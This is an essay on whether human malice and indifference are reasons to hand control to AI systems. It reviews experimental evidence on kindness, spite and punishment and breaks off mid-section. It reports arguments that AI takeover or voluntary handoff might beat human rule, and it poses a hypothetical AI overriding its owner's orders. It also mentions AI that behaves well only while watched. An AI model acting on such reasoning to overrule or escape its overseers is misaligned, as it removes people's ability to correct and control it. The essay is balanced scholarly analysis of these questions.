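# Human malice and indifference as a reason to hand control to AI systems

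## The question and the argument behind it

Most people who write about advanced artificial intelligence assume that humans should stay in charge of it. A few writers question that assumption on moral grounds. They argue that, given how people treat strangers, wrongdoers and animals, the future could turn out better if AI systems made the important decisions instead. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, finds only weak reasons to think that AI systems with human preferences would produce a better universe, by utilitarian standards, than systems without them. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards the view in his title. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, proposes that people should one day voluntarily give up most high-stakes decisions. Critics reply that people are kinder than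 these writers suggest, that AI values are worse or unknown, or that the right to govern does not depend on being good. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, treats the utilitarian version of the idea as a threat to human survival.

Suppose the owner of a poultry company asks a very capable AI system to make chicken cheaper, whatever that does to the birds. The system works out that the cheapest method is to pack the birds more tightly and breed them to grow faster than their legs can bear, and it introduces that method on ten thousand farms. It has understood the owner's instructions and carried them out, and nobody has tampered with it.

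A system like this has *intent alignment*, meaning that it tries to do what the people it serves want, whether or not that is good. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) used the word "aligned" in this sense in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. His definition concerns motive, so an assistant that mistakenly buys apples for an operator who prefers oranges is still aligned if it was trying to please. Christiano treated working out which goals are right as a separate problem. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he described the stereotypical case of misalignment as an AI that wants a great many paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. The poultry case raises a different worry, because the machine is trying to do what its owner wants.

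Now suppose the owner orders the system to stop. *Corrigibility* is an AI system's readiness to accept correction, limits and shutdown, so a corrigible system would stop even if it were halfway through improving the birds' lives and the owner had decided that the improvements cost too much. Good values and corrigibility can therefore require different actions. *Safe AI and moral AI* makes a related distinction between AI whose decisions follow well-chosen ethical norms and AI whose decisions do not unduly harm or endanger people, and argues that avoiding large-scale harm should come first where those aims conflict. Whether anyone should want an AI system that protects the chickens against its owner's orders is a small-scale version of the question in this debate.

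### Three premises

The case for giving AI systems control rests on three premises:

1. *The premise about people.* Human values are bad in ways that one can state, for instance that people give almost no weight to the suffering of farmed animals.
2. *The premise about AI.* Some AI system that people could actually obtain would have better values.
3. *The premise about authority.* Whoever has the better values should have control.

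The conclusion depends on all of these premises. A reader may believe that people treat chickens abominably but doubt that any AI would treat them better, or may be sure that an AI would treat them better but deny that this entitles it to overrule anyone.

The premise about people is the most open to evidence. Researchers can watch what people do when kindness requires giving up money or comfort, ask them what they approve of, and look at the laws and industries they support. But behaviour is a rough guide to values. A shopper who buys the cheapest chicken may not know how it lived, may be unable to afford another, or may know and not care, and the purchase doesn't show which. It also matters whether a bad value would survive *reflection*, which means revising one's values after learning more and thinking longer. An attitude that people would drop after a few hours of learning the facts is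 a weak reason to take decisions away from them permanently.

Then there is the matter of what "bad" means. People may fall short of standards they accept themselves, as when someone thinks cruelty to animals is wrong and pays for it every week. Davidson's comparison mostly uses ordinary human standards of this kind. Or people may fall short only by the standard of a theory they reject. Barnett's main yardstick is *total utilitarianism*, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it. Write *wᵢ* for the well-being of each being *i*, and the theory ranks outcomes by the total

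W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

Total utilitarianism ranks a world of one trillion beings with a well-being of 1 each (a total of one trillion) above a world of ten billion beings with a well-being of 50 each (a total of 500 billion), although the average being in the smaller world is fifty times better off. It gives no extra weight to one's own children or species, and AI Frontiers objects to it for that reason. The choice of moral standard also changes what counts as evidence against human values. Barnett observes that most people would rather keep wild habitats natural than intervene to improve the lives of the animals there. A total utilitarian would count this preference against human values, but a lover of wilderness who is not a utilitarian would see nothing wrong with it.

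Any such sum must also specify whose interests count. A *moral patient* is a being whose interests matter for its own sake. A chicken that can suffer is a plausible moral patient, and a tractor is not. Future AI systems are harder to classify. Barnett explains that a being matters on the hedonistic version of utilitarianism if it is conscious, and on the preference version if it has preferences. An AI system with preferences but no experiences would therefore count only on the preference version. The choice of version matters because digital minds could eventually outnumber people by an enormous factor, and their well-being, if they have any, could outweigh everything else in the total.

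The important word in the premise about AI is "obtain". A defender of the premise has to show that somebody could build a machine with perfect values, that somebody would, and that people could distinguish it from one that behaves well only while they are watching. Researchers can compare AI systems with people directly by giving both the same tests, but those tests measure how existing systems behave in test conditions, and later systems may have quite different training. Commercial incentives also matter, because the poultry company has little reason to buy a system that refuses to make chicken cheaper.

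The comparison can also be unfair if it sets people as they are now against AI as it might become. If the AI in question is a carefully built future system, it should be compared with a future population of people, who will presumably have AI advisers of their own. Whether they would listen to those advisers is another empirical question.

No experiment can establish the premise about authority, so philosophers test it by reasoning from cases. A neighbour may be kinder and wiser than the parents next door, but few people would conclude that she may move in and take charge of their household. However, societies already withhold some decisions from people who would make them badly. Bentham's Bulldog points out in an essay that children cannot vote and few people object. The essay adds that, on several plausible views, the quality of collective decisions matters, not who makes them.

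Even someone who agrees needs a further argument, because good values do not guarantee good decisions. A kind ruler can be ignorant or easily fooled, and can make errors that nobody can then reverse. So this premise is partly an empirical claim about what tends to happen when well-meaning agents hold a great deal of power. Someone who disagrees will say that people are entitled to a share in decisions about their own lives, even if a wiser being could make those decisions for them.

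### Malice, indifference and cruelty

The phrase "bad values" covers motives that need very different remedies. *Malice* is wanting another being to be harmed, as an end in itself. *Indifference* is giving little or no weight to another being's harm, without wanting it. The poultry owner is indifferent, so he would switch to meat grown from cells if it tasted the same and cost less. A man who hurts birds because he enjoys their pain would not switch, because the substitute would not provide the suffering he wants.

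A little arithmetic makes the difference exact. Let *h* be the harm that an action does to others, *w* the weight a person gives to that harm, and *c* the extra cost of a harmless alternative. If nothing else matters to the choice, the person takes the harmless alternative when

w × h > c.

A mostly indifferent person who gives a harm of 100 a weight of 0.01 will sacrifice up to 1 to avoid causing it. If a harmless alternative requires a sacrifice of less than 1, he will choose it without any change in his character. The same alternative would not stop a malicious person, whose weight is negative. If it is −0.5, the weighted harm is −50, and he would switch only if the alternative left him better off by more than 50 in other respects.

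Better technology can therefore improve the conduct of indifferent people and worsen that of malicious ones. Cheap substitutes reduce *c*, while greater power lets a malicious person cause a larger *h*, probably at less risk to himself. Davidson makes this point about a world ruler, arguing that material abundance would remove many of the practical reasons for mistreating others but would not remove sadism or revenge. Evidence that people are selfish therefore has very different implications for a rich future than evidence that they are spiteful, even if the two traits do equal damage today.

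However, there may not be a cheap substitute for every harmful practice, and new technology may create profitable new harms. For example, if AI systems that can suffer turned out to work better than systems that can't, indifferent buyers would have a reason to ignore their suffering.

*Cruelty* is knowingly causing serious suffering, whether from malice, for gain or under orders. An owner who has read the veterinary reports on the birds and goes ahead anyway is cruel for gain, without malice. A customer who has never heard how the birds live is not cruel by this definition, though she may be indifferent. A long list of human cruelties is therefore not enough to establish how much malice there is in the world. *Retributivism*, the common view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if no further good comes of it, is harder to classify. A retributivist's wish for the offender to suffer looks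 like malice, but she regards the suffering as justice and would not wish it on the innocent.

### Four futures

The debate over whether people or AI should have control involves at least four possible futures, not only the two the question suggests. These futures differ in who has the final say and how they got it.

| Future | Who has the final say | How they got it | Whose values matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
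| Broad human control | Many people, through governments, markets and other institutions | They keep a position they already hold | Those of people in general, after laws and bargaining have had their effect |
| One person's takeover | A person or small group using AI | By seizing control without consent | Those of the sort of person who would seize power |
| AI takeover | One or more AI systems | By seizing control without consent | Those of AI systems that people failed to restrain |
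| Handoff | AI systems | People deliberately gave it to them | Those of the AI systems that people chose, or thought they were choosing |

Intent alignment is compatible with more than one row of this table. It may help to prevent an AI takeover, because a system that tries to do what people want will not seize power against their wishes. But the same obedience could make it easier for one person to take over. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse his orders, but intent-aligned machines that answered only to him would obey.

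In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales reserves the term "AI takeover" for cases where AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. He distinguishes three kinds of loss. In *domination*, someone holds illegitimate power over others. In *incapacitation*, people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, including the ability to get food and shelter. In *disenfranchisement*, humans lose their influence over the shape of civilisation. These losses need not occur together, since people might live very well after a successful handoff and still have little say in where civilisation goes. Whether they would also be dominated depends on what makes power legitimate. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who directs the players with their consent and for their benefit, and he denies that such a coach disempowers the team.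 Defenders of handoff would like AI rule to resemble this arrangement. Their opponents doubt that one generation's consent could bind the next, or that people who can never remove their AI rulers are still consenting.

Some possibilities don't fit neatly into one row. Bales mentions a world that widespread AI has made so complex that people struggle to understand or steer it, even though nobody seized power or decided to give it away. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a handoff that would look rather similar from outside, with AI systems making more and more decisions and eventually gaining political rights, but people would have chosen the kind of AI and approved the main steps.

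Evidence about one possible future often has little bearing on another. The atrocities of dictators help show what a takeover by one person would be like, but they are much weaker evidence about broad human control, where laws and rivals restrain the worst people. Bales remarks in a footnote that a cruel dictator's loss of control is a different case from the loss of democratic human control. Good behaviour by AI systems in tests bears more directly on handoff than on AI takeover, because a system that seizes power has already escaped at least one limit that its makers presumably tried to impose. Davidson compares human takeover with AI takeover. Even if he is right that a human tyrant would be worse than a rogue AI, the case for giving up broad human control would still need a separate argument.

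## How people treat strangers in experiments

People have many reasons to be kind to friends and neighbours, including the hope of getting something back. Researchers who want to know how much someone cares about another person's interests therefore often study strangers who will never meet. Their usual tool is the *dictator game*. An experimenter gives one player, the dictator, a sum of money and asks how much to pass to an anonymous second player, who has no say. The dictator keeps the rest, so a purely selfish one would pass nothing.

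### Giving and taking

*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled more than a hundred dictator-game experiments and found that dictators, the players who decide how to divide the money, gave away about 28% of it on average. About 36% gave nothing, 17% split the money equally and 5% gave it all away. Almost two-thirds therefore gave money to a stranger when nothing obliged them to, which looks like good evidence of kindness.

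But the rules of the game may produce much of this giving. If dictators can only give or keep their money, giving is the only way to look decent. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, changed the rules so that some dictators could also take money from the other player. Students at the University of Maryland received $5 each, and the dictators received another $5 that they could share. In the ordinary version, 17 of 24 dictators gave something. When dictators could also take $1, only 16 of 46 gave anything, and when they could take up to $5, only 5 of 50 did.

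If dictators gave simply because they wanted the other player to have more, the option to take should have changed very little, since anyone who preferred giving $2 to keeping everything could still do so. List suggests that people infer from the available choices what others expect of them. Giving nothing then seems more acceptable when taking is allowed than in the ordinary game, where it is the meanest choice. Nicholas Bardsley had already found a similar effect when dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. Engel reported no significant effect of allowing people to take, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked his analysis in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* and found that it reduced giving substantially.

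The effect also appears outside American student samples. In *Give and Take in Dictator Games*, Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2012) ran a similar experiment over the internet with 881 Danish adults, a group close to the general population in age, education and gender. Neither the other players nor the experimenters could tell who had made which choice. The share of givers fell by more than half when dictators could take, and the drop was about as large among older and less educated people as among everyone else.

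| Experiment | Source of the money | What dictators could do | Share who gave | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | Windfall | Give up to $5 | 71% | $1.33 |
| List | Windfall | Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% | $0.33 |
| List | Windfall | Give or take up to $5 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| List | Earned | Give or take up to $5 | 6% | −$1.00 |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Windfall | Give up to 100 kroner | 74% | 29 kroner |
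| Cappelen and colleagues | Windfall | Give or take up to 100 kroner | 34% | −21 kroner |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Earned | Give up to 100 kroner | 71% | 31 kroner |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Earned | Give or take up to 100 kroner | 36% | −24 kroner |

Many people don't take a stranger's money even when they can. When List had both players earn their money by sorting mail for half an hour, 66% of dictators neither gave nor took. Respect for other people's earnings seems to have restrained them. The Danish dictators, however, took about as much from people who had worked as from people who hadn't. List paid dictators twice as much as their partners for the same job, while the Danish players earned equal amounts, so it is unclear how far earning money protects it from being taken.

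These results matter for the argument about control because a person with great power has far more options than a dictator in a laboratory game. Such a person can always take from others and, if powerful enough, can also influence which choices look respectable.

### Lost wallets

Players in a laboratory know that somebody is studying them. To avoid this, *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) used 17,303 "lost" wallets, which assistants handed in across 355 cities in 40 countries. An assistant would go to the counter of a bank, hotel, post office, museum or police station, say he had found the wallet in the street, and hurry off. Each wallet was a transparent card case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some contained no money, and others contained the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers tracked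 which employees wrote to the owner.

Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of the wallets with money, and the rate rose with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum, $94.15. The rate in those countries was 46% with no money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. The researchers collected some of the wallets and got back more than 98% of the cash. Security cameras and bystanders did not explain why the rate rose with money.

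This result is hard to reconcile with the simple rule that people avoid a harm when its weighted size exceeds their own cost (w × h > c). Each extra dollar in the wallet adds a dollar to the owner's loss if the finder keeps it, and a dollar to the finder's cost of returning it. Under this rule, a finder who cares less about a stranger's dollar than about her own should become less likely to return the wallet as the amount rises.

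Cohn and colleagues explain the result partly by people's dislike of seeing themselves as thieves. In surveys, people said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money. Concern for the owner also mattered, since including a key raised the reporting rate by 9.2 percentage points even though the key was worthless to the employees.

Not wanting to be a thief is a valuable motive in ordinary life, but it restrains people only when the harm feels like theft. An official who approves a policy that makes a million strangers slightly poorer may not feel like a thief.

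The World Happiness Report's *Caring and sharing* (2025) concludes that people are far too pessimistic about one another. In Toronto, survey respondents expected strangers to return 23% of lost wallets, while the actual figure in an experiment was over 80%. In the 40-country experiment, the actual rate was 1.8 times the expected one. However, the survey question was about a stranger who finds a wallet. In the 40-country experiment, the assistants gave the wallets to employees at a counter, who may see handling lost property as part of their job.

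Cohn and colleagues also asked 299 people to guess the American return rates for the wallets. The average guesses were 73% with no money, 65% with $13.45 and 55% with $94.15. The actual rates across the three countries were 46%, 61% and 72%, so people seem to have been too optimistic about empty wallets and too pessimistic about those with $94.15. A group of 279 academic economists did somewhat better, but they also failed to predict that return rates would rise with the amount of money. Both groups misjudged how temptation affects people, but it would be a stretch to call this general pessimism about human nature.

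Average return rates also varied widely between countries, from 14% to 76%. Differences in national income did not explain most of this variation. Cohn and colleagues found higher rates in places with more inclusive political institutions and with moral norms that extend beyond one's own group, although this correlation can't show which causes which.

### Paying to make others poorer

An employee who ignores a lost wallet is probably indifferent or busy. Evidence of malice requires people to harm a stranger when they have nothing to gain, or even pay to do it. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, let players give up some of their own money to "burn" other players' money, and the majority did. Celse (2021), in *Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning*, puts the share at two-thirds. Raising the price did not discourage them much,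 as a 10% increase usually reduced burning by less than 10%.

Suppose Ann has $10 and Ben has $20, and Ann can burn Ben's money by paying 10 cents for each dollar she burns. If she burns $10, she pays $1, which leaves her with $9 and him with $10. Together they have lost $11, and nobody has gained anything. If Ann cared only about her own money, she would not burn any of Ben's.

A malicious Ann might burn it. If she gives each of Ben's dollars a weight of *w*, then burning ten of them changes her satisfaction by

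−1 − 10w,

which is positive only if *w* is below −0.1. In other words, she must value each dollar that Ben loses at more than 10 cents.

But Ann may simply hate having less than Ben. If each dollar of his lead bothers her as much as losing *a* dollars of her own, her satisfaction is 10 − 10*a* before the burning and 9 − *a* afterwards, so she burns his money if *a* is greater than 1/9. This envious Ann would stop once she had caught up with Ben, and she would not have started if he had also had $10. The malicious Ann would pay another dollar to destroy everything he had left.

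Much of the burning looks like the envious kind. Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye* found that almost half of the players in a similar experiment burned money and destroyed about 23% of the others' earnings. About three in four players appeared to be levelling ranks. If the same proportion holds among those who burned, only about one player in eight (a quarter of a half) burned for some other reason. Levelling is not obviously a vice, since some of these players may have thought the richer players' winnings were unfair.

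This excuse is less plausible in other experiments. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) gave two players the same amount of money and let each pay to reduce the other's. They played only once, so neither could be taking revenge for an earlier round. Some players still destroyed the other's money, and more did so when it might have disappeared anyway. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) had people play repeatedly. Players rarely destroyed money when the victim could see what had happened, but they did so in almost 40% of their decisions when random losses could hide it.

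That 40% is a share of decisions, not of players, so a few players who destroyed money in every round could account for a lot of it. List's criticism of the dictator game also applies here, because giving people a button that destroys money more or less invites them to press it. Across experiments of this type, the share of players who burn money ranges from less than one in ten to almost half, depending on the details. The victim loses only part of a windfall and usually goes home no poorer than he arrived, so a player might burn the money because he finds it funny, without seriously wanting to hurt anyone.

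### Pain

Experiments with pain are harder to dismiss as a game. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013), Buckels, Jones and Paulhus asked 71 students to choose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs in a grinder, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets or putting a hand in ice water. Just over a quarter chose to kill the bugs, and as many chose to help. A hidden barrier protected the bugs. Students who chose to kill them tended to score higher on a questionnaire about enjoying cruelty.

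A student who picks the grinder may only be avoiding the toilets, so a second experiment by the same researchers is stronger evidence of malice. Players could blast an opponent with loud noise, and the opponent never retaliated. Those with high sadism scores were willing to do a tedious task for the chance to do so. This is malice as defined here, because they gained nothing from the work except hurting someone. The experiment shows that such people exist and that a questionnaire can partly identify them, but not how common they are.

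Estimates of psychopathy come from broader samples. People with strong psychopathic traits are callous, manipulative and impulsive, and feel little remorse. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) combined earlier studies and estimated the rate at 4.5% of adults, but only 1.2% among studies that used the standard clinical checklist. Neither figure measures malice, because most of these traits amount to extreme indifference, and a callous person who sees nothing to gain from hurting a stranger may not do it.

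*Harm to Others Outweighs Harm to Self in Moral Decision Making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014) provides evidence on the other side. The researchers paired 160 people anonymously and had one member of each pair trade money against electric shocks, which were sometimes for the decider and sometimes for the stranger. Most deciders demanded more money to shock the stranger than to shock themselves. On average, deciders gave up about 20 pence per shock to spare themselves and about 40 pence to spare the stranger.

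Taken literally, this means they gave the stranger's pain twice the weight of their own, showing far more concern than the dictator who takes $4.50 from someone across the corridor. A less flattering explanation is that a decider knows how much a shock hurts her but can only guess how much it hurts someone else, and she may want to avoid the guilt of guessing wrong. Still, people who enjoyed strangers' pain, or didn't care about it, would not have paid extra to prevent it. Most participants would, however, deliver the shocks for enough money.

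### Orders

The best-known experiments on cruelty concern obedience. Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, published the first results in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). He told 40 men from the New Haven area that they were helping with research on memory. Each man was to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time from 15 volts to 450. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. When a man hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue, and 26 of the 40 went up to 450 volts.

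One variation of Milgram's experiment helps separate cruelty from malice. *Obedience to Authority* (1974) describes a version in which the men chose the level of every shock themselves instead of following orders. Thirty-eight of 40 never went past 150 volts, the point at which the learner first protested strongly. The other two went much further, one of them to 450 volts. By contrast, most men in the original experiment, who were under orders, did something they had every reason to think was terrible.

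Researchers who have gone back to Milgram's records doubt whether the participants really believed they were hurting the learner. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, examined an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, in which participants who fully believed that the learner was in pain were less likely to obey to the end than those who had doubts. Hollander and Turowetz (2017), in *Normalizing Trust*, studied recordings of interviews held straight after the sessions. Of 46 obedient participants, 33 said at some point that they had not thought the learner was being harmed. Some were surely making excuses, as people do when they have just behaved badly, but the assistant's analysis suggests that some of the doubt was real.

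Researchers also disagree about why the others went on. Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2014), in *Nothing by Mere Authority*, argue that people cooperate in such settings because they believe in the cause, which in Milgram's laboratory was science. In their version of the task, appeals to the value of the research worked better than telling participants they had no choice. On this view, a cruel leader needs followers who think they are doing good.

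Under either explanation, most of the cruelty in these sessions depended on the man giving the instructions. Fourteen of the first 40 participants refused to finish, and a ruler who relied on obedient machines would not face such refusals.

### From volunteers to rulers

These results may apply only partly to people with great power. The worry about student samples is the easiest to answer, because the Danish adults behaved much like students and the wallet experiment involved ordinary employees in 40 countries. The worry about observation is more serious, because players destroyed far more money when they could hide doing so. This suggests that some decent behaviour depends on being watched, and a powerful enough person can avoid being watched. Yet the employees who received the wallets did not know they were in an experiment, and many went to some trouble for a stranger.

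The small stakes are a bigger obstacle to applying these results to people with great power. The largest sum in the wallet experiment was less than $100, and no dictator game has put control of a country at stake. It is unclear whether the experiments overestimate or underestimate how well such people would treat others. Great power makes larger thefts possible, but someone who already has everything gives up little by leaving other people alone.

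The people who gain power are not a random sample either. Suppose that 3% of adults are malicious and that a malicious person is five times as likely as anyone else to end up with great power. The malicious share of the powerful is then

(0.03 × 5) ÷ (0.03 × 5 + 0.97 × 1) ≈ 13%.

Nobody knows the true multiplier. It is presumably higher for people who seize power by force than for those who win elections, and it matters much less where many people share power and can remove one another. The experiments are therefore a better guide to broad human control than to a takeover by one person.

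### How common is each motive?

No experiment has sorted the same people into malicious, indifferent and generous groups, so any estimate of each group's share is a rough judgement. The shares also depend on the situation. The estimates below are for an adult who deals anonymously with a stranger, has no grievance against them and is not acting under orders.

Perhaps 10% to 35% of people show *generosity*. In the American and Danish experiments, these shares of dictators gave away windfall money even though they could have taken up to the full amount. The ordinary dictator game would put the figure above 60%, but too much of that giving disappears when the rules change for that figure to be reliable.

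Perhaps 1% to 10% of participants show *malice*. One in eight players in Zizzo's experiment may have burned other players' money for reasons other than levelling, and some of those were probably bored or curious. In Milgram's laboratory, two of the 40 men who could choose the shock level went far past the point where the learner protested. Taking hidden money burning at face value as malice would raise the estimate, possibly to a quarter or more.

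*Indifference*, or something close to it, would then account for the remaining 55% to 89%. Most of these people won't take money a stranger has earned, and many will return his wallet, but they won't give up much for him when nobody expects it. The estimate is least certain for physical harm. If people everywhere behaved like the deciders in Crockett's experiment, a majority would count as generous when a stranger's pain is at stake, even though they are stingy with their money.

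## The wish to see wrongdoers suffer

Those estimates leave out people with a grievance, and grievances account for a lot of the harm people wish on one another. Someone who would never hurt a stranger for fun may want a thief to suffer, and may want it very much if he robbed her mother. If such wishes are common and strong, they are in one way more worrying than indifference, because no easy substitute for the suffering will satisfy them.

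A person can punish without wanting anyone to suffer. A father who takes away his son's phone may only want the boy to do his homework, and would happily use a painless method if it worked as well. Researchers therefore try to separate punishment valued for its effects from punishment valued because the offender deserves it.

### Desert and deterrence

The two main theories of punishment recommend different sentences. According to *deterrence* theory, a punishment should be just severe enough to prevent future crimes. According to *desert* theory, which is the retributivist view, it should be proportionate to the wrong. Imagine a fraud that brings in $1,000, with a probability *p* of getting caught. A fine of *F* dollars makes the fraud a losing bet when

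p × F > 1,000.

If the police catch half of all frauds that gain $1,000, a fine of just over $2,000 is enough to deter people from committing them. If they catch one in twenty, the fine has to exceed $20,000. Someone who punishes to deter should therefore want heavier sentences for crimes that are hard to detect. They should also want them for crimes that get into the newspapers, because a well-known sentence frightens more people, even though neither the difficulty of detection nor the publicity changes what the offender deserves.

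In *Why Do We Punish?* (2002), Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson used these differences to find out which theory people follow in practice. In their first experiment, 336 Princeton students each read about a crime and recommended a sentence. Some read about an embezzler and others about a man who illegally dumped toxic waste to increase his profits. In another version, the embezzler either sent the money to his company's underpaid workers overseas or spent it on high living and gambling debts. The researchers separately varied how hard the crime was to detect or how much publicity the sentence would get.

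When the crime or the motive was worse, the average recommended punishment rose from 4.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point severity scale, or roughly from several months in jail to slightly more than a year. Making the crime harder to detect or more widely reported moved the average by only about a tenth of a point, which could easily be due to chance.

People's stated motives for punishing differ from those their sentencing suggests. In a later experiment in the same series, participants strongly favoured deterrence in theory but still sentenced according to desert. Science News' *Why people punish* reports a similar mismatch in Carlsmith's later work with mock jurors, and quotes him as saying that "people don't seem to know why they punish". Carlsmith and his co-authors also cite older research in which people who said they supported the death penalty as a deterrent did not change their minds when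 they saw strong evidence that it deterred nobody.

The students may have been trying to deter crime but done it badly, since most people have never worked out how a sentence should vary with the chance of arrest. However, when the researchers asked a separate group of 117 students which theory made detection rates relevant, 68% correctly chose deterrence, so most of them could see the connection. The first group's lack of reaction to detection and publicity is stronger evidence than their reaction to worse crimes, because a sensible believer in deterrence would also try harder to prevent toxic dumping than petty embezzlement.

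A third reason to punish is to keep dangerous people away from the public. In *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), the same team varied how likely an offender was to commit similar crimes again. Sentences rose with the seriousness of the offence but not with the risk of another one. The one exception was a violent man whose behaviour was due to a brain tumour. People wanted to lock him up to prevent further harm rather than to give him what he deserved.

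### Punishment that the offender never learns about

People can recommend a sentence in a questionnaire without paying anything. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) charged people to punish, and designed some of the punishments so that they could not deter anyone.

Their main participants were 111 young men in Zurich, who played a series of games with different strangers. In each game, the participant and a bystander could entrust 5 Swiss francs each to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied this money by a number between two and six. The trustee then chose to return none, a quarter or half of it to one of the two, while a computer decided what the other would get. The participant then received another 5 francs and could spend some or all of it on punishing the trustee, who lost two francs for each franc spent.

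In the open version of the game, the trustee received a letter telling him whether he had been punished. In the hidden version he never found out, and he couldn't work it out from his payment because he did not know how much money he had started with. The participants had to pass a quiz to show that they understood the difference. In some games the computer made all the decisions about returns, so the trustee had done nothing wrong however little he sent back. Each motive predicts a different pattern:

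| Motive for punishing | Trustee finds out | Trustee never finds out | Computer chose the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | More punishment for unfair returns | No difference | No difference |
| Retribution | More punishment for unfair returns | More punishment for unfair returns | No difference |
| Envy or general spite | More punishment for unfair returns | More punishment for unfair returns | More punishment for unfair returns |

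Participants punished unfair trustees more than fair ones even when the punishment was hidden. They also spent more on punishment when the trustee had deliberately kept the money than when the computer had made that choice for him, so envy and spite could not fully explain their behaviour. Deterrence, or at least the wish to send a message, also mattered, since unfairness had a larger standardised effect on the likelihood of open punishment (1.08) than on that of hidden punishment (0.61).

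After the games, participants rated how much each motive had influenced them. Retribution averaged 1.75 out of 5, and deterrence averaged 3.06. The deterrence ratings correlated with what people had done in the games (r = 0.42), but the retribution ratings did not (r = 0.02). Perhaps people are embarrassed about wanting revenge, or don't notice that they want it.

These results show that some people will pay to make a wrongdoer worse off when no good can come of it, but not quite that they want him to suffer. A trustee who gets a smaller payment in the post, without knowing that it could have been larger, loses money but has nothing to be upset about. Someone who wanted him to feel bad would prefer to punish him openly. Part of the extra spending on open punishment could therefore be retributive too, as Crockett and colleagues acknowledge.

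Participants also punished more when the trustee had cheated them than when he had cheated the bystander, and the evidence for hidden punishment on a bystander's behalf was weaker. This looks more like revenge than impartial justice. Krasnow et al. (2016) suggest that even punishment on behalf of others protects the punisher. In their experiments, people who didn't know how a player would treat them judged him by his mistreatment of someone else, and the more they expected him to mistreat them too, the more they punished him. Once they knew how he treated them, they acted on that instead.

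### Punishment and cooperation

Even a purely vengeful punisher may do some good by accident. Economists study this with the *public-goods game*, in which each member of a group can contribute to a project that benefits everyone. In one common version, four players receive 20 tokens each. Every token that a player puts into the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including the player who contributed it. Afterwards, players can assign one another deduction points, which cost the punisher one token each and the target three. A player's earnings are therefore

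20 − g + 0.4G − a − 3r,

where *g* is the player's own contribution, *G* is the group's total contribution, *a* is the number of points the player assigns and *r* is the number received.

A token in the project is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gives it up. Selfish players will therefore contribute nothing, although everyone would be better off if they all contributed. Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth, a free-rider, contributes nothing:

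| Situation | Each contributor earns | Fourth player earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| Fourth player contributes nothing | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Each contributor then assigns him 2 points | 22 | 26 | 92 |

The punishment removes the free-rider's advantage, since he would have earned 32 tokens by contributing. It costs each contributor two tokens, but each will get eight more in the next round if he starts contributing. In the final round, however, the same punishment destroys 24 tokens and achieves nothing within the game.

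In 2002, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published an influential experiment on this kind of punishment. According to *Explaining Antisocial Punishment*, they found that anger leads people to punish selfish players, which promotes cooperation. Researchers came to call this punishment *altruistic* because the punisher pays and others benefit. The experiment with hidden punishment casts some doubt on the name, since many people evidently punish without caring whether anyone benefits.

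Later work showed that this good result depends on where the players live. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the game described above. Each group played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, players contributed an average of 29% of their tokens in the least cooperative city and 90% in the most cooperative.

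Much of this variation went along with a kind of punishment that earlier researchers had largely ignored. Some players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and his co-authors call *antisocial punishment*. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and common in Muscat and Athens, and in some places players punished generous contributors as harshly as free-riders. Where it was common, punishing low contributors did little to make them contribute more.

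Revenge seems to explain part of this. Nobody was told who had punished whom, but a free-rider could guess that the generous players were responsible, and across the cities as a whole, people who had been punished in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next. Herrmann and colleagues also found more antisocial punishment in countries with weaker norms of civic cooperation and a weaker rule of law. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* describes the economist Herbert Gintis's attempt to link low antisocial punishment to democracy, but notes that China had little antisocial punishment despite scoring poorly on political freedom. Such comparisons can't establish much about national character, because they rely on only one or a few groups of students from each country.

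The free-riders who retaliated may well have thought that the generous players deserved it. Even a sincere wish to punish wrongdoers can therefore do a lot of damage, because people disagree about who the wrongdoers are and tend not to count themselves among them.

### Eternal punishment

Most of the punishments in these experiments were mild. Althaus and co-authors, who study the dangers of fanatical ideologies, asked 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia about the most extreme punishment imaginable. They based their main results on the 1,084 who met their standards for careful answering.

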